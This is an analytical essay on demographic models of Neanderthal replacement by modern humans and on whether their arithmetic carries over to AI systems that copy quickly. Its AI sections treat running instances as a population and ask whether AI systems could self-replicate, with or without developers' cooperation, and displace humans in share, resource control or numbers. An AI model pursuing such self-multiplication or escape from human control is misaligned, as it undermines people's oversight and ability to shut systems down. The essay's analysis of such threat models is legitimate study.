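# Small demographic edges and fast-copying AI: what Neanderthal replacement models imply

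## The Neanderthal comparison and the terms it uses

Neanderthals were a human population of Europe and western Asia that disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans began moving into the same territory. Several researchers have modelled that disappearance in terms of births and deaths. In their models, one population can replace another if its members have slightly more surviving children or die at a slightly lower rate, even without a large difference in individual ability.

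The same arithmetic applies to anything that multiplies, including AI systems. A person takes about 25 years to replace a parent, while an operator with the right hardware can copy a running AI model in hours, and often in minutes. If a small difference in growth could end the Neanderthals over thousands of years, could numbers and copying speed decide a contest between humans and AI systems, and how soon? Replacing years with hours in an old formula is not enough to answer this, because an AI system has no biological parents and somebody usually pays for the machine it runs on.

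### What happened to the Neanderthals

Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, date the Neanderthals' presence in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago to around 40,000 years ago. The end date is for the continent as a whole, and some regions may differ, such as Iberia, where the timing is still uncertain according to *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*.

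Modern humans were present in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago. Across the continent, they may have coexisted with Neanderthals for 5,000 to 6,000 years. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) gives that shorter range for France and northern Spain. Based on these figures, contact lasted between 50 and 200 human generations.

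The two populations also interbred. Living people outside sub-Saharan Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal ancestry on average, with individuals ranging from 1% to 4% (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*). So the Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population, but a small part of their DNA survived in the population that replaced them.

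Researchers still dispute why Neanderthals vanished. One older suspicion is that their small, inbred groups were already in genetic decline. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues examined DNA from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France and found that harmful mutations had not built up over time, which counts against that suspicion, at least for this part of the range. A difference in birth or death rates describes how one population displaced another but leaves the cause of the difference open, so it is compatible with explanations based on climate or competition. A lower death rate, for example, must have a cause, such as better food, milder winters or less disease.

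### Births, deaths and limits

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people live in one valley. Each group has 40 births a year, a birth rate of 4%. Each year 38 people die in the eastern group and 39 in the western group, so the death rates are 3.8% and 3.9%. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, which is 0.2% per year in the east and 0.1% in the west.

The eastern group has a demographic edge, meaning a difference in birth or death rates that favours one of two populations. Its edge is one fewer death per thousand people per year, which people in the valley would probably not notice. The growth-rate difference is the eastern growth rate minus the western one, or 0.1 percentage points per year.

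The size of a demographic edge depends on the unit of time used to measure it. If a generation lasts 27 years, an edge of 1% per generation is about 0.04% per year, and a reader who confuses the two units will misjudge the speed of replacement by a factor of 27.

Generation time is the average time between a parent's start and its offspring's start. For people, it is the average age at which they have children. In *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023) estimated it from DNA. The mix of new mutations that parents pass on changes as they age, so the team modelled that change in 1,247 Icelandic families and then applied the model to 25.3 million genetic variants of known approximate age. They estimated an average of 26.9 years over the whole period, with a peak of 29.8 years around 38,000 years ago, not long after the last Neanderthals.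 The standard errors are three to four years, and the long-run averages for the ancestors of today's Europeans and Asians are lower, at 20 to 21 years. "Some 25 years" is therefore a reasonable but rough figure for modern humans.

Carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can sustain, limits this kind of growth. If the valley's game and plants can feed 3,000 people, hunger will raise deaths or lower births near that number until growth stops. Archaeologists also use carrying capacity to estimate where Neanderthals could have lived. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues, 2025) includes it as one of five variables in a model of Neanderthal habitat, with others such as rainfall and winter cold.

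A small edge in growth rate becomes dangerous to the slower-growing population when both populations share a ceiling on their combined size. Competitive exclusion is the principle that two populations dependent on exactly the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) illustrates it with a hypothetical savings bank that pays one depositor 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to their holdings. After enough repetitions, the depositor earning 2.01% has all the money. The ceiling on combined funds represents the finite food and shelter of a real environment, and the interest rates represent how fast each population multiplies.

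Hardin limited the principle to two populations that live in the same territory, make their living in the same way, and do not interbreed. Neanderthals and modern humans did interbreed, so even the original case fits the textbook version imperfectly. Hardin also conceded that field observation cannot refute the principle taken alone. When two similar species persist side by side, ecologists keep the principle and conclude that the species must differ in some overlooked way. The principle works best as a conditional claim that if two populations depend on the same limiting resource, the slower-growing one disappears. Whether they share that resource has to be established separately, with evidence.

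Population shares can also change by chance, without any demographic edge, which is called drift. Two equally fertile groups of 50 people on an island will rarely stay at exactly 50 each, since a few childless couples in one group are enough to make the numbers unequal, and over many generations one group may die out. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, found in simulations that drift between equally large populations is slow and equally likely to favor either one, whereas even a small edge makes the outcome faster and close to certain. The fact that one population replaced another is therefore weak evidence of an edge until we consider the speed of the replacement and the starting numbers.

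### Weights, instances and compute

A trained AI model is stored mainly as its weights, the numbers that training has produced. They form a file, usually of several gigabytes or more, that anyone with access can copy. A stored copy does no work until someone runs it, and each running copy is called an instance. Running an instance takes compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. In practice, that mostly means graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips with enough fast memory to hold the weights.

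Loading the weights takes up only a small part of a model's startup time, even on a server that is already set up to run it. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed the start of a new instance on a server that already had the software installed and the weights on its own disk. Models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) took between 57 and 85 seconds to start, and loading the weights took 5% to 11% of that time. One model with 7 billion parameters took 74.3 seconds, including 6.9 seconds to load the weights and 24.4 seconds to translate the model into efficient code for the chip. Most of the rest was spent launching the software and working out how much memory the model would need.

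Larger models take longer. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured around 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at about 70 billion, and 300 seconds above 400 billion. A human generation of 26.9 years is about 2.8 million times as long as five minutes. That ratio is nearly useless for converting between the two kinds of population, because the measurement starts only when a suitable machine is free, equipped and available to the operator. Finding and paying for such a machine can take far longer than five minutes.

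Another difficulty with treating a start-up as a birth is that an ordinary instance, such as one answering questions about tax law, has no part in producing the next one. Providers launch more instances when a burst of requests exceeds what the running ones can handle, or when some of them have crashed. The on-demand platforms that Kim and colleagues describe stop an instance when the requests stop. The number of ordinary instances therefore depends on customers' demand and operators' decisions.

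A population in the demographic sense needs members that contribute to its growth, so Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count only active units. An active unit is a running AI system that can help add further systems to its population. Copying weights, acquiring compute or restarting a system on another machine does not by itself enlarge the population. A controlling program and the helper programs inside it count as one unit if they act as one system.

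Growth is then additions minus losses, as it is for people. The loss rate is the fraction of active units that drop out in a given period because someone shuts them down or cuts them off, or their resources run out. A population of 100 active units that adds 10 a day and loses 12 a day shrinks, even if each new unit takes only a minute to start.

### Three outcomes that "replacement" can mean

For the Neanderthals, "replacement" covers three separate outcomes. Their share of Europe's population fell to zero, others took over the land and game they had lived on, and they died out. With AI systems, some of these could happen without the others.

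A change in share is a change in a group's proportion of the combined total. Suppose the human population stays at 8 billion while the number of running AI instances grows from 80 million to 800 billion. The human share falls from 99% to 1%, though no one has died or lost anything. The same happens in Hardin's bank if the confiscations stop. If the deposits start out equal, after a thousand years the share of the depositor earning 2% would fall from half to a little under 48%, while his balance would grow about 400 million times over.

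A group loses control over resources when it no longer decides how land, energy, money or machines are used. This can happen with no change in headcount. If one family buys all the farmland in a district, the other households may be as numerous as before, but they now depend on that family for food. A large headcount doesn't guarantee control either. The 800 billion instances in the example might all run on machines that people own and can switch off.

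A fall in absolute numbers means that fewer members of the losing population are alive. This can happen without a competitor, whenever deaths outnumber births and nobody moves in. If a competitor is the cause, its growth must affect the other population's births or deaths. In the valley, it does so by reducing the food available. Once the two groups together reach the carrying capacity, each additional person in the east leaves less food for the west, so the west's population falls in number as well as in share.

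Replacement time is the time one population takes to go from a stated starting share of the combined total to a stated final share. It measures only that change in share. A replacement time of a few weeks for AI systems could be correct even if the human population kept its size and its ability to shut those systems down. Concluding that humans would lose either one requires additional premises about who controls the compute and whether people and AI systems depend on the same scarce resources.

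### The steps of the translation

Carrying the Neanderthal result over to AI systems takes these steps:

1. Read from a hominin model the size of the demographic edge, its unit of time, and the population shares at the start and the end.
2. Convert the edge into a growth-rate difference and calculate the replacement time.
3. Choose what counts as an individual, a birth, a death and a generation in an AI population.
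4. Find what limits the growth of that population, and replace the copying time with the growth rate that the limit allows.
5. Check whether active units could add to their own numbers faster than they are lost, with and without their developers' cooperation.
6. Check whether humans and AI systems compete for the same limiting resource, and how quickly human numbers could fall if they do.
7. Weigh the headcount by ability, using the human-equivalent: the amount of AI work that matches one person's output on a stated task.

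## What the hominin models calculated

The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow modelled the meeting of Neanderthals and modern humans in a 1989 chapter of *The Human Revolution*. Later accounts tend to reduce his result to the claim that a death rate 2% higher among Neanderthals would have led to their extinction in about 30 generations. The 2% figure is the best-known number in this literature and also the hardest to use, because applying it to another population requires knowing what period it covers.

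### The missing unit in Zubrow's 2%

*Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics* (Roberts and Bricher, 2018) reviews the earlier mathematical models, and its account differs from the popular claim. One of the two Zubrow models it describes, from 1989, combined starting population sizes, growth rates, rates of competition and the probability that the populations would meet. Every meeting put Neanderthals at a disadvantage. Zubrow ran the model more than 300 times with different values. A small set of values let both populations coexist for a reasonable number of generations, but Neanderthals almost always died out between 2,500 and 7,500 years after contact.

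This review attributes the 2% to a second model, which Zubrow published in 2000 and whose parameters include age structure, relative fertility and mortality. In that model, Neanderthals went extinct 1,000 to 7,500 years after contact when their mortality was about 2% higher than that of modern humans and the two groups interacted directly. Thirty generations of 27 years is about 800 years, shorter than the fastest of these results. Scherjon's *Virtual Neanderthals* (2019) adds another discrepancy, because it lists the 1989 model as one with a lower Neanderthal birth rate and cites other work for higher mortality.

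Neither account gives the unit of the 2%, so "2% higher" could mean two additional deaths per hundred people or a death rate 1.02 times as high. Roberts and Bricher note that Zubrow did not reveal the equations of the 1989 model, and they could only infer that both models advanced in discrete steps.

The table below shows how much the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would change under each reading over 30 generations, or 810 years, if the two groups differed in no other way.

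| Reading of "2% higher mortality" | Shift in the ratio over 30 generations |
|---|---|
| A death rate 1.02 times as high, where one person in 35 dies each year | 1.6-fold |
| Two more deaths per hundred people per generation | 1.8-fold |
| Two more deaths per hundred people in each five-year age class | about 25-fold |
| Two more deaths per hundred people per year | about 11 million-fold |

If the populations start out equal, a 1.8-fold shift in their ratio leaves Neanderthals with 35% of the combined total, far from extinction. Two extra deaths per hundred people per year would shift the ratio by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, over 1,000 years. At that rate, a population of 70,000, the top of the published estimates for Neanderthals, would die out in under 600 years.

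The unit of Zubrow's 2% therefore remains unknown, and converting the figure to another reproduction speed would be a mistake. Even knowing the unit would not be enough, because the extinction time cannot be attributed to the mortality difference alone. In the model, contact with modern humans also reduced Neanderthal numbers.

### Edges worked back from the date of extinction

In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* (1998), the physicist J. C. Flores gives Neanderthals and modern humans the same birth rate, which falls as their combined number rises because they draw on the same limited food and territory. They differ only in their death rates. Flores multiplies the Neanderthal death rate by a "parameter of similarity", s, to get the modern human one. An s of 1 would make the two populations identical, and with any lower value the Neanderthals disappear.

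Flores put s between 0.992 and 0.997, so modern humans in the model die at a rate 0.3% to 0.8% lower than Neanderthals. That is one or two fewer deaths a year per 10,000 people, a difference too small for archaeologists to see in a collection of bones.

Flores calculated the range for s rather than measuring it, using an extinction time of 5,000 to 10,000 years and an individual lifetime of 30 to 40 years from the archaeological literature. Dividing 30 by 10,000 gives 0.003, hence 0.997 at one end, and dividing 40 by 5,000 gives 0.008, hence 0.992 at the other. He therefore assumed the extinction time, although Roberts and Bricher summarise the paper as demonstrating that a slightly higher death rate is enough to cause extinction in 5,000 to 10,000 years. He also gave no starting populations, and his formula for the extinction time gives the time in which the ratio of Neanderthals to modern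 humans falls only 2.7-fold.

Flores noted that his s is "curiously close" to a figure for stone tools. Neanderthals made a flint knife with 111 blows in four stages and modern humans with 251 blows in nine, which gives a ratio of 0.995 in blows per stage. Nothing in the model connects blows per stage with death rates, so the match is best treated as a coincidence. His extensions of the model are more informative. A constant inflow of modern humans changed the time to extinction but did not prevent extinction. When he let modern humans spread across space, they advanced as a front while the Neanderthals retreated.

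Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) also worked backwards from the known outcome in *Living on the edge*, but they left modern humans out. They began with 35,000 Neanderthal women and girls in three regional groups and let some young people move between groups. They projected the population one year at a time using a Leslie matrix, a table of yearly survival and birth rates for each age. They took the average rates from living and past hunter-gatherers and from great apes, varied them randomly every year, and ran each scenario 10,000 times. With the initial rates, the population stayed roughly stable.

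They then lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20, most of them first-time mothers, and kept everything else the same. This age group makes up about 10% of the female population and initially had 0.1415 daughters per woman per year. The team counted any population below 5,000 as extinct because they judged that it could no longer recover. A 2.7% cut in fertility brought the average population below 5,000 within 10,000 years, and an 8% cut did so within about 4,000.

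The simulated outcomes behind those headline figures varied considerably. With a 2.7% cut in fertility, only 53% of the populations died out, after 11,242 years on average. With an 8% cut, 93% died out, after 4,811 years on average. Even with no cut, 26% died out, so chance alone could end a population that was stable on average. The cut may also have been much larger for the eastern group. One of the paper's tables gives that group's initial fertility as 0.17, which would make its "2.7%" cut a 19% cut, but another table gives 0.1415 for all three groups.

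The results were more sensitive to infant survival. A 0.4% reduction led to extinction in about 10,000 years, and a 1% reduction in almost 6,000. The paper also reports extinction in 20 years after a 5% reduction. That is hard to reconcile with its other settings, because everyone past infancy has a yearly survival rate of at least 95.5%, so about 14,000 of the original 35,000 should still be alive after 20 years.

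A fall from 35,000 to 5,000 is an average decline of 0.02% per year over 10,000 years, or 0.05% over 4,000 years. The lower rate equals the top of Flores's range. Both studies adjusted a rate until it fitted roughly the same period of disappearance, so the match is not independent confirmation. Any steady decline that lasts 10,000 years has to be about this slow.

### An edge compared with chance

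With an edge this small, there may have been no edge at all, and the Neanderthals may have lost by chance. Shultz and colleagues simulated both cases in the same model. They placed 100 bands in a line, 50 Neanderthal on the left and 50 modern human on the right. In each time cycle, every band has a 1% chance of dying, and a copy of a neighbouring band replaces each one that dies. Almost everywhere, both neighbours are the same type, so nothing changes. At the border they differ, and the two sides compete for the empty place. "Fitness" in this model is the probability of winning such a contest, so the edge is measured per border contest.

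Under drift, each group is equally likely to be the final winner. If modern humans win 52% of contests, the team's formula gives them a 98% chance of final victory, compared with 88% if they win 51%. But winning 52% of contests means winning 8% more than the Neanderthals do, a larger edge than in Flores's model, where the death rates differ by less than 1%.

Drift took about 250,000 cycles to eliminate one side. When modern humans won 55% of contests, replacement took about 50,000 cycles. At 52%, which already makes their victory nearly certain, the same formulas give about 120,000 cycles, so drift takes only about twice as long.

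To convert cycles into years, Shultz and colleagues considered how long a band would have to last. If drift caused replacement in 10,000 years, each band would survive only four years on average, too short for a child to grow up. If bands last 20 years, drift would need 50,000 years, and this mismatch is their main argument against drift. But by the same conversion, the 52% edge, which is barely large enough to guarantee replacement, would take about 24,000 years. That is too slow to explain the replacement, and only the 55% edge fits into 10,000 years.

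They make two further arguments. The first is that modern humans also replaced archaic populations in Africa and the Denisovans, an archaic population known mainly from Asia. If each of the three replacements were a fair coin toss, modern humans would have a one-in-eight chance of winning all three. That is suggestive but weak evidence, since one-in-eight events are common. The second is that in the drift simulations, the losing side often pushed deep into its rival's territory before it died out. If drift explained the replacement, Neanderthals should have left tools or bones in Africa, but archaeologists have found none there.

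The best-developed case for chance is Kolodny and Feldman's (2017) *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*. Their simulation begins with Neanderthal bands in Europe and the Levant and modern human bands in Africa, and neither type has an advantage. At each step one band dies out and a randomly chosen band from the same region replaces it. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and may take the empty place.

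If migration runs only out of Africa, Neanderthals always disappear eventually, whatever the population sizes, because new bands can arrive after modern humans die out in Europe but not after Neanderthals do. The time until Neanderthals disappear grows roughly with the square of the number of bands Europe can support.

Kolodny and Feldman tested whether this process could be fast enough, assuming 12,000 years of coexistence. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject the model only if territories changed hands less often than about once every 500 years. They cite rates for recent traditional societies of 2% to 30% per generation, or from about once every 1,250 years to once every 80, though most of those societies were settled farmers in much larger groups. If the calculation is scaled to an overlap of 5,000 years, close to the current estimate for Europe, territories would have to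 change hands about once every 200 years. That is still within the cited range, so the shorter overlap weakens the drift explanation but doesn't exclude it.

The two teams reach such different conclusions about drift partly because they arrange the bands differently. In the line of 100 bands, only the places next to the border can change type, and an average place gets a new occupant 2,500 times before drift eliminates one side. In Kolodny and Feldman's main model, any band in Europe can supply the replacement, and their 12,000-year test allows as few as 24 changes of occupant per territory. Real hunter-gatherers moved through a landscape with many fronts and corridors, which falls somewhere between a single line and complete mixing.

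The teams also disagree about what counts as an advantage. Shultz and colleagues regard one-way migration as an unstated advantage, because it is hard to see why one population could settle in the other's territory but not the reverse. Kolodny and Feldman had already pointed out that the known Neanderthal range ended in the Levant, and they also ran versions with migration in both directions. In those versions, the population from the larger region wins more often than its share of the total would suggest, because it sends out more migrants and they arrive in a region with fewer rivals. Africa's size could explain a larger population there without any difference between the people, so a drift model can fairly include unequal starting numbers. One-way migration is harder to defend, because we would also expect a lack of Neanderthal sites in Africa if Neanderthals had tried to settle there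 and failed.

A 2025 model explains the replacement by interbreeding rather than the death of whole bands. According to its abstract, quoted in Mind Matters (2025), small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal populations and mixed with them. Because the modern human population was larger, this inflow could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years without any selective advantage. Neanderthals' descendants survive in this model but carry ever fewer Neanderthal genes, and no one has to die earlier or have fewer children. Even 10,000 years is much longer than the 5,000 to 6,000 years of overlap now estimated for Europe, so the model requires a longer period of contact, perhaps beginning in the Levant.

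### Small numbers and culture

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether Neanderthals could have gone extinct without a competitor. They used software that conservation biologists apply to endangered animals. They gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, so the model assumed no demographic difference between the two populations. Without added pressures, such a population grows by about 0.8% per year. The team tested initial populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people, with ten runs of 10,000 years for each setting.

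Inbreeding alone threatened populations of 50 but not those of 100 or more, as long as its effects were no worse than those measured in modern humans. Degioanni and colleagues' threshold of 5,000 therefore looks severe, although the Neanderthals in their model had no spare growth to recover with.

The Allee effect was more dangerous. People in a sparse population have trouble finding partners and have fewer helpers for hunting and childcare, so births fall as the population shrinks. A population of 1,000 went extinct in all ten runs when the share of women giving birth in a year fell from 33% to 25%, which means the average interval between births rose from three years to four. Intervals among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so Vaesen and colleagues conclude that an ordinary slowdown in births could have been enough to cause extinction.

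A quarter fewer births is a much larger reduction than the 2.7% in *Living on the edge* because the baselines differ. A population that grows by 0.8% per year has to lose about a fifth of its births before it stops growing, while a stable one shrinks after any loss. Nobody has measured the strength of the Allee effect in Neanderthals. The timing of the extinction is also hard to explain, because the genetic studies that Vaesen and colleagues cite indicate that the Neanderthal population was already small some 400,000 years ago and survived at that size for a very long time. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that arriving modern humans may have split Neanderthal groups apart, worsening the Allee effect. Modern humans would then have contributed to the extinction without competing for food.

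Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) studied the opposite problem of how a small population of newcomers could displace a larger resident one. Roberts and Bricher describe the model as a pair of competition equations in which each population also has a level of culture, such as the size and quality of its toolkit. A higher level of culture raises a population's carrying capacity, and culture also interacts with population size. An initially smaller group of modern humans can then exclude a large Neanderthal population. This is more likely if populations grow faster than culture changes, if modern humans are much better at learning, or if a lead in culture directly makes them stronger competitors. Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) attributes the modern humans' success to cultural organisation. The headline fits only some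 of the conditions, since a much greater ability to learn is arguably a form of "smarts".

In Flores's model, modern humans die slightly less often than Neanderthals at any population size, while in the cultural model they can raise their maximum population size. They can therefore overcome a small starting population, but only if their culture is far enough ahead or can become so.

### The models side by side

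The years below can be compared only with care, because some are results, some are assumptions, and the end points differ. The conversion to years for the line of bands assumes that a band lasts 20 years.

| Model | Edge and its unit | Starting populations | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubrow (1989) | Disadvantage for Neanderthals at each contact, size varied | Varied over 300 trials | Extinction | 2,500–7,500 years in almost all trials |
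| Zubrow (2000) | About 2% higher mortality, unit unknown, plus contact | Not established | Extinction | 1,000–7,500 years |
| Flores | 0.01–0.02 percentage points lower death rate per year | None given | 2.7-fold fall in the ratio | 5,000–10,000 years, assumed in advance |
| Degioanni and colleagues, smallest cut | 2.7% lower yearly fertility at ages 18–20 | 35,000 females, no competitor | Fewer than 5,000 | 11,242 years on average; 53% of runs died out |
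| Degioanni and colleagues, largest cut | 8% lower yearly fertility at ages 18–20 | 35,000 females, no competitor | Fewer than 5,000 | 4,811 years on average; 93% of runs died out |
| Shultz and colleagues, small edge | 52% against 48% per border contest | 50 and 50 bands | One type holds every place | 120,000 cycles, or 24,000 years |
| Shultz and colleagues, larger edge | 55% against 45% per border contest | 50 and 50 bands | One type holds every place | 50,000 cycles, or 10,000 years |
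| Shultz and colleagues, drift | None | 50 and 50 bands | One type holds every place | 250,000 cycles, or 50,000 years |
| Kolodny and Feldman | None; migration out of Africa | Neanderthals in Europe, modern humans in Africa, sizes varied | No Neanderthal bands left | Compatible with 12,000 years for many settings |
| Vaesen and colleagues | None; births fall in small populations | 50 to 5,000, no competitor | Extinction | Within 10,000 years |
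| Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) | Higher carrying capacity through culture | Many Neanderthals, fewer modern humans | Competitive exclusion | Conditions for exclusion, not a date |
| Genetic dilution (2025) | None; repeated immigration and interbreeding | Modern humans more numerous overall | Almost complete genetic substitution | 10,000–30,000 years |

The Flores model is the easiest to convert to another reproduction speed, because its edge is a difference in yearly death rates and both populations share one limit on population size. Degioanni and colleagues modeled fertility cuts in a population that declines by itself, so the cuts amount to an edge for modern humans only if modern human numbers held steady or grew. Converting an advantage per border contest also requires an assumption about how often bands meet.

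### How much a sufficient edge can explain

Scherjon raises the most direct objection to models that give one population an edge. If researchers assign Neanderthals a lower birth rate or a higher death rate and the simulated Neanderthals die out, the result is no evidence that real Neanderthals had that disadvantage, because the modellers assumed it. The objection is sound about the cause of extinction, but the models still show how small a disadvantage can lead to it. Few people would guess without a calculation that one or two extra deaths a year among 10,000 people could matter so much.

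Not every competition model ends in replacement. Roberts and Bricher describe a 2000 model by Faria in which Neanderthals and modern humans can coexist, and neither competition, genocide, disease nor interbreeding is enough to cause extinction. They could not tell whether the values that permit coexistence came from archaeological data or only from the structure of the equations. Sørensen (2011) found that food shortage and climate change were not enough to explain the extinction and suspected an infectious disease brought by modern humans.

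Roberts and Bricher built a more general model, with separate birth and death rates for both populations and a third equation for their prey. They ran it under four hypotheses about the extinction. In all four, Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years of modern humans' arrival, which is consistent with the archaeological dates. A model with this many adjustable values can fit the extinction date under several incompatible explanations, so a good fit is poor evidence for any one of them.

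Some philosophers of biology argue that demography is never a stand-alone cause, so a demographic explanation can't be an alternative to one based on climate or competition. Population size, birth rates and death rates all have causes themselves. A population may be small because its environment is poor or because its members reproduce less successfully, and on this view "small numbers" is then another name for the effect of those causes.

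The objection applies most strongly to claims that Neanderthals died out through small numbers alone. Vaesen and colleagues can answer that their model addresses a narrower question, whether a population of that size would have been at risk even without competitors. That question is legitimate, but answering it doesn't explain why Neanderthal groups were so small, or why they died out when they did after surviving earlier cold periods.

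The models that give one population an edge also assume that the edge lasted. Flores's death rates stay fixed for 5,000 to 10,000 years, or roughly 190 to 370 generations, through large swings in climate. If the advantage had switched between the populations every few centuries, much of its effect would have cancelled out. The models also assume that both populations shared a single limit on their combined size, which archaeologists dispute. Animal bones from a French site and chemical traces in human bones suggest that both populations mainly ate large grazing animals, with modern humans eating more fish. Other researchers argue that Neanderthals hunted in woodland and modern humans on open plains, so competition between them was limited.

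A very small edge would have been enough for modern humans to replace the Neanderthals if it persisted and both populations depended on the same limited resources. We don't know whether this happened, because nobody has measured the birth and death rates of either population, and migration, interbreeding or the Allee effect can produce a similar outcome without an edge.

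## Turning a small edge into a replacement time

One formula relates the size of a demographic edge to the time replacement takes. It follows from the two equations in Flores's model, and epidemiologists also use it to track virus variants. Applying it to AI systems requires an extra assumption about how shorter generations affect the edge.

### From two equations to one ratio

Flores writes N for the number of Neanderthals and C for the number of modern humans. Their rates of change are:

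dN/dt = N(F − β)

dC/dt = C(F − sβ)

Both populations have the same birth rate, F = α − δ(N + C), where α and δ are constants. The Neanderthal death rate is β, and the similarity parameter s makes the modern human death rate slightly lower.

The brackets are the two growth rates. Subtracting the Neanderthal rate from the modern human rate cancels F and leaves a growth-rate difference of β(1 − s). The ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans therefore falls by the same fraction every year:

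N/C = A₀ × e^(−β(1 − s)t)

A₀ is the ratio at the start, t is the time in years, and e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

Because the births cancel, we can calculate how fast the ratio changes without knowing the birth rate or the carrying capacity. If a famine lowers both birth rates by one percentage point in the valley where two groups grow by 0.2% and 0.1% a year, their growth rates fall to −0.8% and −0.9%. Both groups shrink, but the first still gains on the second by 0.1 percentage points a year.

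Solving for time gives the general formula:

replacement time = ln(final ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ growth-rate difference

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the ratio is the favoured population divided by the other one, so a 1% share is a ratio of 1 to 99 and a 99% share is a ratio of 99 to 1. If the valley groups start out equal, the faster one reaches 99% after ln 99 ÷ 0.001, or about 4,600 years. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) uses the same relationship for viruses. If an established strain and a new one each grow at a constant rate, the logarithm of their ratio changes linearly over time, with a slope equal to the difference in their growth rates.

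The births cancel exactly only because Flores put the edge in the death rate. If modern humans had 1% more births instead, the growth-rate difference would be 1% of F, which shrinks when food runs short and births fall. Similarly, Blanquart and colleagues show that a virus variant that infects a fixed percentage more people per case gains ground faster when transmission is high. In these cases, the formula must use the average growth-rate difference over the whole period, which may differ from the one researchers measure at the start.

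### What Flores's extinction time measures

Flores defines the time of extinction as 1 ÷ (β(1 − s)). At that time, his equation gives e^(−1), so the ratio has fallen only 2.7-fold.

With a lifetime of 35 years and an s of 0.995, this time is 35 ÷ 0.005, or 7,000 years. If the two populations began with equal numbers, Neanderthals would still make up 27% of the total after 7,000 years. For the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans to fall from 1:1 to 1:10,000 takes ln 10,000, or 9.2, times as long, which is about 64,500 years. Modern humans reached northwestern Europe some 47,000 years ago. If the two populations had been equal then, about one in 800 Europeans would be a Neanderthal today under these values.

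The same correction changes Flores's estimate of the edge. If we keep his extinction times of 5,000 to 10,000 years and his lifetimes of 30 to 40 years, but require the ratio to fall from 1:1 to 1:10,000, then s lies between about 0.93 and 0.97, not between 0.992 and 0.997. Modern humans would need 9 to 18 fewer deaths a year per 10,000 people, instead of one or two. If they began as 1% of the combined population, the edge would have to be 1.5 times as large. The ratio of 0.995 that Flores found in the making of stone knives falls within his original range but outside the corrected one.

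The corrected edge is still small, at one or two deaths a year per thousand people, so Flores's qualitative point still holds. Immigration would reduce it further. In the version where he adds a constant inflow of m modern humans a year, their growth rate rises by m/C. This increase is largest when modern humans are few, so immigration shortens the early part of the replacement most.

### A 2% edge at three reproduction speeds

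The formula also works with time measured in generations. *Interbreeding conditions for explaining Neandertal DNA in living humans* (Neves, 2018) models a mixed population of constant size in which the average modern human has 1 + h children for every child the average Neanderthal has, so the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals is multiplied by 1 + h each generation.

Suppose h is 0.02, an edge of 2% per generation, and the favoured population starts at 1% of the total. For it to reach 99%, its ratio to the other population must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.02, or 9.19 ÷ 0.0198, which is about 464. The table converts that number into times, which are arithmetic results and not forecasts.

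| Generation time | Time for 464 generations | Growth-rate difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 11,600 years | 0.08% per year |
| 5 days | 6.4 years | 0.4% per day |
| 3 hours | 58 days | 16% per day |

The starting share has a fairly small effect on the replacement time because the formula takes its logarithm. A population that starts at one in a million needs 930 generations to reach 99%, only twice as many as one that starts at one in a hundred. Halving the edge also doubles the time, so an error in a measured edge is usually more serious than an error in a headcount.

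Total population size also has little effect if there is an edge. In Neves's model, if the two groups start at equal size and modern humans have a 1% edge, the Neanderthals disappear in about 690 generations when the combined population is 1,000 and about 1,160 when it is 100,000. Under drift alone, his formula gives about 1,400 generations for the smaller population and 140,000 for the larger one. Neves concluded that even a 1% edge would have ended the Neanderthals too soon, because they and modern humans seem to have alternately occupied some caves in Israel for a very long time. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz reached the opposite conclusion for Europe, because drift looked too slow there.

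Both the formula and Neves's model assume that every member of one population competes with every member of the other. In the line of bands that Shultz and colleagues simulated, competition occurs only at the border, and replacement time grows in proportion to the number of bands. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate replacement time for populations that meet only along a front.

### The assumption behind the short times

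The drop from 11,600 years to 58 days depends on the edge staying at 2% per generation while generations shorten from 25 years to three hours. If the edge instead stays at 0.08% per year, replacement takes 11,600 years however quickly the two populations reproduce. The formula is equally valid in both cases, although the results differ by a factor of about 73,000.

Which answer applies depends on what causes the edge. Safer childbirth helps at each birth, so its benefit per generation would plausibly stay the same if generations were shorter. Better protection from cold helps each winter, and a shorter generation includes fewer winters, so the edge per generation would shrink.

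The hominin evidence doesn't support applying a per-generation edge to AI systems. All the models describe people whose generations last roughly 20 to 30 years, so researchers can't use them to see what happens to the edge when generations become thousands of times shorter.

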